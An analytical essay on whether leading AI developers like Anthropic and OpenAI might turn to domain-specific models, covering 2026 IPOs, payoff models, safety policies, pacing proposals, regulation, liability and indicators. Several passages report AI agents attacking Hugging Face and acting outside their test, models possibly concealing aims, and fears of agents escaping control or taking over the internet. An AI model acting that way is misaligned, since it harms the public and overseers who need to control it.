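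Anthropic has already suffered for one kind of restraint, refusing to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases. Its revenue still grew rapidly, so a company can refuse an important customer and prosper, at least while many others want its product.

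### Anthropic and OpenAI on the stock market

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offering raised $81.3 billion, more than any before it (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares were priced at $83 and opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed the day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

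OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put the company's value at $852 billion. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI had not yet made a final decision about when to sell shares. Because the filing is confidential, it gives the public no accounts to compare with Anthropic's.

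Anthropic's legal structure gives its leaders unusual freedom to hold back. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the directors. The founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders therefore couldn't vote out the board for delaying a model.

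Anthropic's structure protects its leaders' right to hold back but does little to reduce the financial cost, because investors could still sell their shares. At a valuation of $2 trillion, investors were paying about 30 times Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue, which makes sense only if they expected that revenue to grow much larger. If Anthropic announced that it was giving up general models, its share price would probably fall sharply, making it harder to raise more money and to keep employees who own shares.

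### Companies that also earn from their rivals

A cloud company, which rents out computing, can make money from AI without having the best model. Google's Gemini competes with Claude, yet Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. Willison (2026), citing Anthropic's presentation to investors, notes that Anthropic also trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and AMD. Microsoft, which also sells computing, owns part of OpenAI.

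The two-company example can include this. Suppose one company supplies its rival's computing and keeps a share *k* of the rival's revenue as profit. If the supplier builds general models, it takes 30 of the rival's revenue, whatever the rival does. It therefore loses 30*k* of its own profit from the rival:

supplier's gain from building = 20 − 30*k*

If the supplier keeps a quarter of its rival's revenue, its gain from not holding back falls from 20 to 12.5. Holding back would be more profitable only if the supplier kept more than two thirds. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 55 per cent of its revenue on computing and infrastructure. Several suppliers shared that money and had their own costs, so none can have kept close to two thirds of Anthropic's revenue as profit. Selling to rivals reduces what a cloud company loses by holding back, but probably not enough to make holding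 back the more profitable choice.

The larger difference is what happens when the strategy fails. Microsoft and Google have other profitable businesses, so they could survive with a small share of the market for models. Anthropic depends on selling models and owes large fixed payments. In the example, a company that held back alone would have revenue of only 20. If it owed 25 for computing it had already ordered, it could go bankrupt.

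But cloud companies would also lose income if every developer held back, because they earn more when customers use more computing. Microsoft can afford to let OpenAI build the most advanced models partly because it profits when OpenAI sells them, so it has less reason to want OpenAI to stop.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its own models might conceal their aims. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover the damage from a catastrophe. A company can't lose more than it owns, so other people would bear most of that damage.

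In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) criticises the filing for containing little about the risks to everyone else. The imbalance isn't surprising, because a prospectus exists to inform investors, but it shows which losses a company has to account for.

Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Anyone who believed that building a general model created a risk that large would have an overwhelming reason not to build it, even if it brought in 80 per cent of the market's sales. Amodei can consistently hold this view and still build such models if he thinks others will create most of the risk whatever Anthropic does.

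The example changes considerably if he is right. Suppose the danger lowers each company's payoff by 40 as soon as anyone builds general models, and a second developer doesn't lower it further.

| One company's result | Its rival holds back | Its rival builds general models |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 50 | 20 − 40 = −20 |
| It builds general models | 80 − 40 = 40 | 50 − 40 = 10 |

Each company now does best by copying its rival. If both hold back, neither wants to start building, because each gets 50 by holding back and would get only 40 by building alone. If one builds, the other does better by building too. This fits Anthropic's position that it would expect to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Here the companies mainly need to be confident about what the others are doing, and may not need a penalty.

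Both Anthropic and OpenAI have written this reasoning into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what safeguards it requires. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

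Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company originally promised to stop training or releasing more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough, though later versions already let it lower its safeguards if a less careful rival had moved ahead. The third version, published in early 2026, loosened the policy much further. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to meet the stricter standard when it has a significant lead, and to match competitors that have strong safeguards. It makes no equally firm promise for the more likely case that a close competitor has weaker ones.

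Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training models while its competitors continued. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic described its policy change as a pragmatic response to politics and competition, and denied giving in to the market. Fortune also concludes that the company's own rules now constrain it significantly less.

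Critics reply that a safety promise matters most when a company has a lot to lose by keeping it. A policy that applies fully only when a company is comfortably ahead no longer fully applies in close races, which Armstrong and his colleagues found most dangerous. The companies also decide for themselves whether a rival's safeguards are weaker and whether their own arguments are strong enough. And if every developer reasons that it adds only a little to an existing danger, the total danger can become very large without anyone breaking a rule.

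OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the rival it is responding to limits how far its standards can fall, but they could still fall a long way if that rival had almost no safeguards. Kaplan's argument is also weaker if each additional developer creates new danger, as in the first example. A second company has its own models that thieves could steal and its own agents that could escape control. It also gives the first company a reason to hurry.

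The companies can fairly answer that they might have abandoned a stricter policy once it became too burdensome. With a published exception, outsiders at least know when the rules will change, and OpenAI must announce when it uses its own. Such exceptions make the policies more honest but less useful to a competitor that wants to know whether it can safely hold back.

One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress, which the company defines roughly as fitting two years of earlier progress into one. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet this definition. It released Claude Fable 5.2 a week later. The next day, it said in another amendment to its filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

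Once the threshold is met, Anthropic has to strengthen security, monitor its internal work more closely and publish an argument that the risks are acceptable, but it doesn't have to stop. If that argument relies heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it. The trustees are well placed to refuse because they have no money at stake, but Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule them.

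## Could agreements or laws change the choice?

A company that would hold back if its rivals did the same needs assurance that they will. Companies can try to provide that assurance by agreement, or governments can impose the same limits on everyone. In 2026 people proposed or tried both. Most of the measures would limit the pace of development or the autonomy of AI systems. Only two would limit the breadth of a system's capabilities, the limit that would push companies towards domain-specific systems.

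| Measure | What it would limit | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A wait before a new model helps to build the next | Pace | Anthropic waits 14 days; no law requires it |
| Outside evaluators working inside AI companies | Nothing directly, but they can check other limits | Anthropic has begun; OpenAI has promised to follow |
| US government access to models before release | Pace of release | Voluntary on paper |
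| EU duties for general-purpose models | Nothing directly, but they apply only to broad models | In force since August 2025 |
| EU human oversight duty | Autonomy in high-risk uses | Postponed until at least December 2027 |
| Britain's Manchester Compact | Mainly autonomy | A proposal for 2027 |
| Liability that rises with a system's breadth and autonomy | Breadth and autonomy together | Aguirre's proposal |
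| Public purchasing that prefers narrow tools | Breadth | A recommendation for policing |

### The calls for a slower pace

In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signatories include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress until people could no longer understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

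*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a request for the option to slow AI development in case the technology advances faster than its developers can handle. The staff were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the request.

Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to slow the improvement of their models now. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

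He thought earlier proposals for a pause had made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous agents. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so he expected an extra year or two of safety research to reduce the risk considerably.

Under his plan, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China's.

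Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours. None of them said how much slower development should be, and Hassabis added that the details needed work. Altman was a little more specific over the following days. Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that he promised to admit evaluators too. He also said that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, because safety checks were worth the delay. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that OpenAI would begin without waiting for Congress.

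### What companies have done since

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Microsoft was not among the six companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team test that monitoring, hire an outside auditor to test it again, and make a board committee responsible for fixing any faults.

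The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only a start (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On the same day, OpenAI announced products that would act more independently and for longer, including a personal assistant. The announcement did not break the accord, because a company can follow all four layers of checks while making its systems broader, more autonomous and more capable.

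Anthropic has done more than the accord asks. It began working with evaluators from METR, and on 30 November it announced a delay to its next model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that pre-training would start in January instead of November, or later if the company was not satisfied with its safety work. Anthropic used the time to move staff into security and fixed more than 18,000 security faults in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

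A delay of six weeks or more has a downside for Anthropic, so it is better evidence of restraint than a signature. But outsiders cannot tell whether the company would otherwise have been ready in November.

Amodei and Altman published essays on 30 November calling for restraint, which news sites covered in early December. Both men had already asked for a slower pace in September. Amodei's new essay added details of what a law should contain and what Anthropic would do without one. Altman added a call for "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", which could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

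Altman's limit would be hard to apply because somebody would have to decide which abilities count. A model can be better than any mathematician at mathematics and still worse than a good manager at running a project. Altman had already presented three pacing proposals to OpenAI's staff in October. According to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, the company would probably have difficulty getting other developers to agree on any of them.

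### How much a waiting period would slow research

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements of a good law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on the overall pace of AI development. It still rejects a complete pause as impractical and undesirable.

The speed limit is the most precise of the five. A company that finished a model much more capable than earlier ones would have to wait before using it to improve the abilities of later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Amodei's suggestion of a wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a government agency could extend. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own.

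A wait delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers can continue with the older model. Suppose the new model would make research *r* times as fast as the old one. Work that takes *w* days with the old model would take *w*/*r* days with the new one, so the wait costs:

delay = *w* − *w*/*r*

| Effect of the new model on research speed | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
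|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The wait has little effect while each model is only slightly better than the last, but it has nearly its full effect if a model suddenly makes research ten times as fast. This suits Amodei's purpose, since he most wants to prevent a sudden acceleration.

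The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI will escape human control after six more generations of models, and that all progress stops during each wait. Even then, people would gain only 84 days. Waits of 90 days would gain them about a year and a half, which is within the range Amodei hoped for. If each new model only doubled the speed of research, the gains would be half as large.

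Häggström concludes that a company that might destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do. Amodei replies that careful companies can make the whole industry safer by setting an example that others copy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that other companies copy Anthropic's good practices, but points out that its example also encourages them to race.

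Evaluators could enforce a wait by checking records of which model the researchers used. Deciding which research counts would be harder. If an engineer uses the new model to repair a data-processing program, the repair may help with safety tests now and with the next training run later.

### Objections from the White House, rivals and researchers

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, responded to the September endorsements by daring the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their proposal was an attempt to shape regulation in their favour or to influence the election. Sacks had a fair point, because a company that believes in pacing can begin immediately. Anthropic has since met part of his challenge, but its wait is much shorter than the one it recommends for everyone.

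Trump objects to regulation itself. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). A US law that enforces a slower pace is unlikely while he holds that position.

An agreement without a law behind it could violate competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. Amodei's plan would have the government exempt some agreements about pace. Huamani and Chan quote a response to Amodei's essay by Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere. Gomez wrote that a small group of companies should not write the rules behind such an exemption, and objected that the most powerful ones were all based in one country. A limit designed by the leading companies could also protect them from smaller rivals. A public agency could reduce that risk by setting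 the limit itself.

Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution argued that independent audits remain voluntary and under companies' control until the companies publish firm commitments. Evaluators whom a company can dismiss may find faults, but they can't force the company to fix them.

Competition from China is the strongest objection to a long slowdown. Amodei accepts it in part, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese developers would move ahead. If the lead were six months and each new model doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would use up the lead in four generations. This calculation assumes Chinese developers would keep their present speed, but they would slow down too if they depend on distilling American models, as US security agencies allege.

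Amodei wants to protect the lead with export controls while governments look for an agreement. He expects a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, to be the easiest to agree on, and a limit on self-improving AI to be much harder. The United States and China have set up a hotline for AI incidents, which should help in an emergency but does not slow AI development in either country.

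### A slower general model is still general

*Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes the models that Amodei wants to slow down as large general-purpose systems. Amodei does not ask companies to make them narrower. If every company followed his plan, they would build the same kinds of model but release them later.

Amodei's waiting period restricts a model's use in one field, AI research, for a few months and leaves it free to work in every other field. Suleyman's 2025 proposal was almost the reverse, since each of his systems would work in only one field. If automated research is the main danger, Amodei's restriction targets it more directly and gives up far fewer of AI's benefits.

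Pacing might still help specialised products indirectly, because more companies could recover the cost of tuning a small model before a better general model replaced it. But these companies would mostly be adapting general models, so the leading developers would have no new reason to stop making them.

### Europe's two kinds of duty

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and high-risk uses. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document how they made the models, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

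These duties make general-purpose models slightly more expensive to build, because they don't apply to a developer that trains a system for only one task. But the added cost is small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and have continued to build them.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales, the maximum would be about $2 billion. In the two-company example, a developer with sales of 80 would pay at most 2.4, far below the penalty of 20 needed to change its choice. A company can also avoid the fine by following the rules, which it can do without making its model narrower.

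The human oversight duty concerns autonomy and covers uses that the law classes as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants, assessing credit and some police work. The supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, overrule it and stop it. An employer or bank that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

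This duty applies to both narrow and general systems. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

Two details of the law do favour specialisation. A system used in a high-risk field can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it does only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories, and does not profile people. And a company that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants takes on the duties of a supplier. Many employers would rather buy a recruitment product from a firm that has already done the legal work.

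Both details encourage companies to sell specialised products, but a recruitment firm can still build its product on GPT or Claude. The strongest objection to the oversight duty is that someone who can legally overrule a system may add little if they cannot judge its work. The law will therefore probably change how people use AI in sensitive fields, but not which models the leading companies train.

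### American checks before release

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary arrangement that would let the US government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement, but the government showed that same month that it could still stop a release.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls normally restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that companies now face something close to a licensing system in practice.

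The government can therefore impose a serious cost on a company with very little warning. A firm that sells access to its best model loses income every day the model is unavailable, and its customers may move to a competitor. But a specialised model could also worry officials if it were good at breaking into computers or designing viruses. The best way for a company to avoid government intervention is to leave out or restrict those abilities, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable, while keeping the rest of the model broad.

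A delay before release also does not slow research inside the company. During the 30 days, its staff could use the new model to design the next one, and would know more about its abilities than anyone outside. Under Amodei's waiting period, customers could use the model immediately while the company's own researchers waited. A government that wanted to slow automated research would need a rule like his.

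Secrecy is the main weakness of the American system. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose how the system works. Companies cannot design a model to meet a standard they have not seen, and the public cannot tell whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked its maker. Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the government when it had to withdraw its models.

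A law could set clearer rules, but none of the versions Anthropic has proposed would make a company choose a narrower model. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. By 30 November Amodei was arguing that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

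### Britain's proposed compact

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use the role to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the prime minister's office, lists the compact's four subjects: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

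The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it is a better place to discuss the fear of falling behind than a group of democracies. In its account of Trump's November meeting with Xi Jinping, China spoke of keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Countries may therefore find it fairly easy to agree on the principle of human control.

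G20 members would find it harder to agree on what control requires. If a person must approve every important action, the compact would restrict agents' autonomy and remove some of their commercial value. If someone only has to be able to switch the system off, most companies could sign now and change very little. The G20 works by consensus, so its members are likely to settle on wording that the least willing of them can accept.

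Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Until some country turns the principles into law, the compact would not change a company's choice and would add little to its costs. The compact's duty to disclose incidents could still be useful, because companies need to know what their rivals are doing before they can agree to slow down.

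### Making companies pay for harm

Liability law decides who pays when a product causes harm. It could favour narrow systems without banning general ones, if developers had to pay more for the harm that broad and autonomous systems cause.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes strict liability for developers of systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy, which means they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any of the companies responsible. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems would face lighter rules.

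Under Aguirre's rule, a company whose coding assistant gradually gains independence could become strictly liable for whatever goes wrong once the assistant can release software without review. The company could return to lighter rules by training a narrower model or by making a programmer approve each release. Approval is much cheaper to introduce, so the rule would probably reduce autonomy more often than breadth. It would still be one of the few measures that give companies a financial reason to limit either.

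In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that companies' liability should depend on whether they took reasonable care, and that obeying a new AI law should not protect them from claims. This approach rewards care but gives no special advantage to narrow systems, because a company that carefully tested a broad, autonomous agent might also pay nothing if the agent caused harm.

Even strict liability may not deter a rare catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that a general system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The average cost is $500 million a year, less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. If the chance were one in 50, the average cost would be $10 billion a year, which might well change the company's plans. But a company that could not pay $500 billion would go bankrupt, so it would never bear the full cost of the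 risk. Liability works better for frequent, smaller harms such as deleted records or mistaken payments.

Foreign competition also weakens liability. A victim who wins in an American court may be unable to collect from a Chinese developer whose model anyone can download. Joint and several liability would help, because the victim could sue the American company that used the model.

Two lawsuits filed in November 2026 test what existing law can do. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The harm came from agents that acted outside their test, so a victory for California would mainly encourage companies to contain and monitor their agents better, which they could do without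 making the models less general.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) explains that the non-profits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

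If a court granted that request, the order would change the companies' choice more than any other measure here, because narrower systems would be one of the few things they could still develop. However, a judge may be very reluctant to decide an industry's future under a state business law, and the order would not bind developers in China. The case could also do harm by giving other executives a reason to stop issuing warnings that plaintiffs could use as evidence.

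### What insurers will cover

Insurers can make liability matter before anyone goes to court. A business that buys AI usually wants to know that its insurance will pay if the system injures a customer or gives disastrous advice. To set a price, the insurer has to estimate how often such harm will happen. It can estimate this fairly well for software that reads mammograms, because later diagnoses show the software's mistakes. It has much less evidence about an agent that does different work every day and runs on a new model every few months.

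Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to systems that create text, images, code or other content. A general model fits that definition, but a system that only classifies medical scans may not. A hospital whose policy contains the exclusion would have a reason to choose the scan classifier, even if a general model were equally accurate.

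But the definition does not depend much on how general a system is. A chatbot that answers questions about one bank's accounts also creates text, so the exclusion could apply to it too. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a wider exclusion for some policies. It covers any use of AI, so it gives narrow systems no advantage.

Insurance exclusions are also likely to affect customers more than developers. Anthropic has told investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, and it continues to build general models. A large developer can promise to pay its customers' losses, which a small specialist may be unable to afford. Insurance would favour narrow systems more clearly if insurers charged much less to cover those that had passed suitable tests than to cover general agents.

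### Public purchasing

Governments can influence AI companies by choosing what to buy. A purchasing rule could require a public body to describe the task it wants done, test a narrow tool on it, and buy a general system only if the narrow one is not good enough. Relins and Birks similarly advised police forces to use narrow tools where possible.

Suppose a city council wants written records of its meetings. A transcription tool would be enough, and staff could check its work by comparing a few pages with the recording. A general assistant could also transcribe the meetings, but it might be able to read the council's email and draft its policies too. The rule would make the council explain why it needed those extra abilities before paying for them.

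This is the only measure in the table that directly favours narrower systems, and a government could introduce it without an international agreement. It could make a difference in fields such as health care and policing, where public bodies are major customers. It would do less to change how companies develop AI, because a supplier could sell a council a transcription product that runs on a general model. To reward companies that train narrow models, the rule would have to cover the underlying model as well as the product.

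The strongest objection is that a hospital that bought a separate tool for every task might end up with dozens of products, each with its own contract, security checks and training. One general assistant would be easier to manage and might be cheaper. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their assistants to US federal agencies for $1. A small specialist company cannot match that price, so a purchasing rule would have to include the cost of checking a system's work as well as the cost of buying it.

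US federal purchasing decisions and proposals have so far had other aims. In November 2026, the chairmen of two House committees recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work, which would restrict where models come from but not how general they are. Earlier that year, the administration told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, to punish the company for setting limits.

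## What would show that companies had changed strategy

No law or agreement proposed by December 2026 would force a leading developer to specialise. One lawsuit could, but it will probably fail. If a developer specialised anyway, the best evidence would be what it trained, sold and spent money on. Its announcements would be a poor guide, because companies still building general models also publish safety rules and launch medical products.

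A change of strategy here means a leading developer stops trying to make its best general model more capable and moves most of its research to systems for single fields. Developing general models more slowly or setting tighter limits on autonomy would not count.

### What makes a sign useful

A useful sign is an action that requires the company to give up something valuable, is hard to reverse and can be checked by outsiders. It is also much more likely if the company has changed strategy than if it hasn't. Selling the chips reserved for the next general model would meet all of these conditions, while a speech praising specialised AI would meet almost none.

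Anthropic's delay to its next model is a harder case. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't expect a large loss, though other news may have contributed to the rise. The delay is also easy to reverse, because Anthropic decides for itself when to start training.

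Outsiders can't easily check it either. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had finished pre-training one group of models and moved on to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another thought that somebody inside the company would expose a fake pause. The evaluators now working at Anthropic could tell whether the pause is real if they can see its computing records.

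Even a genuine delay would be weak evidence that a company had turned to domain-specific systems. Anthropic wanted better security and alignment before it trained its next generation of models, and a company that didn't intend to specialise could want the same.

### How much a sign should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. If *p* is the probability someone gives to a change of strategy before seeing a sign, *a* is the chance of the sign if the strategy has changed, and *b* is the chance of the sign if it hasn't, then:

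probability after seeing the sign = *pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The numbers in the table are invented, and both rows start from a 10 per cent belief that a company has changed strategy.

| Sign | Chance if strategy has changed | Chance if it hasn't | Belief if the sign appears | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company publishes a code of conduct | 0.8 | 0.5 | 15% | 4% |
| The company cancels a general training run | 0.3 | 0.01 | 77% | 7% |

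In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 100 have changed strategy. Eighty of those 100 publish a code, but so do 450 of the other 900, so only 80 of the 530 companies with a code have changed. Far fewer companies cancel a run, but 30 of the 39 that do have changed strategy.

In this example, most companies that change strategy don't cancel a run, perhaps because they have just finished one. Someone watching only for cancellations would therefore miss most of the changes, which is a good reason to watch several indicators at once.

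Weak signs can add up, but only if they are independent. Three independent signs as informative as the code would raise the estimated probability of a change in strategy from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent. But if a company publishes a code, launches a medical product and announces a hospital partnership as part of one marketing campaign, the three together may be little more informative than one.

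### Nine indicators

| Measure | What would count as a shift | Reading in early December 2026 | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth: share of research computing spent on general models | A large fall that lasts at least a year and that an auditor confirms | Anthropic published a snapshot of its computing use in September; regular audited figures are still a proposal | The company may count a general base model as part of a specialised product |
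| Breadth: mix of new models | A leader's main releases are models trained for one field, and its general model stops improving | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 are all general | General models already in development may keep appearing for months after a change |
| Breadth: the next general training run | The company cancels it and sells the chips or uses them for other work | Anthropic has delayed a run until at least January | A delay may be part of the normal training cycle |
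| Breadth: an ability that rivals sell | A leader leaves it out of every model, including those its own staff use | Anthropic blocks some cybersecurity and biology work in Fable, but approved customers can use Mythos | The company may have been bad at it anyway |
| Autonomy: limits in products | Agents need approval for important actions, and customers can't turn this off | OpenAI has announced more independent products; Microsoft has drafted stopping points for its agents | People may approve actions without reading them |
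| Pay and hiring | Bonuses depend on results in single fields, and general training teams shrink | Anthropic has moved staff into security and safety work | A company may hire doctors to improve a general model |
| Charters and contracts | A term forbids broader models, and somebody outside the company can enforce it | Anthropic's trust generally elects most directors, but the company's stated purpose doesn't limit breadth | The company may be able to change the term later |
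| Securities filings | The company tells investors to expect most of its income from single-field systems | Anthropic tells investors it wants Claude to handle assignments lasting weeks | Lawyers often list risks that managers think unlikely |
| Lobbying | The company supports a law that would stop its own general models | Anthropic wants audits and a slower pace, but no limit on breadth | The company may expect the law to fail or to hurt its rivals more |

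Anthropic's delay is the strongest evidence for a change in strategy, and it concerns pace. The evidence on breadth is against a change. The evidence on autonomy is mixed, because Microsoft's limits are still a draft while OpenAI is preparing to release more independent products.

### Following the research computing

The share of research computing that goes to general models is the most direct measure in the table, because developers have a limited supply of chips and must choose what to train on them. This share is hard to obtain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives outside estimates for five leading developers, but each estimate combines computing for research, training and serving customers.

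Anthropic has begun to publish more. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates its computing power. The company expects these figures to change if developers coordinate to slow down, so the September figures could serve as a baseline. Outside evaluators are supposed to monitor the same measures.

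*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how every developer could report how it uses its computing power. A company would record each job that runs on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran and what data it used. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs into those that make models more capable and those that don't. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group. An outside auditor would check the results.

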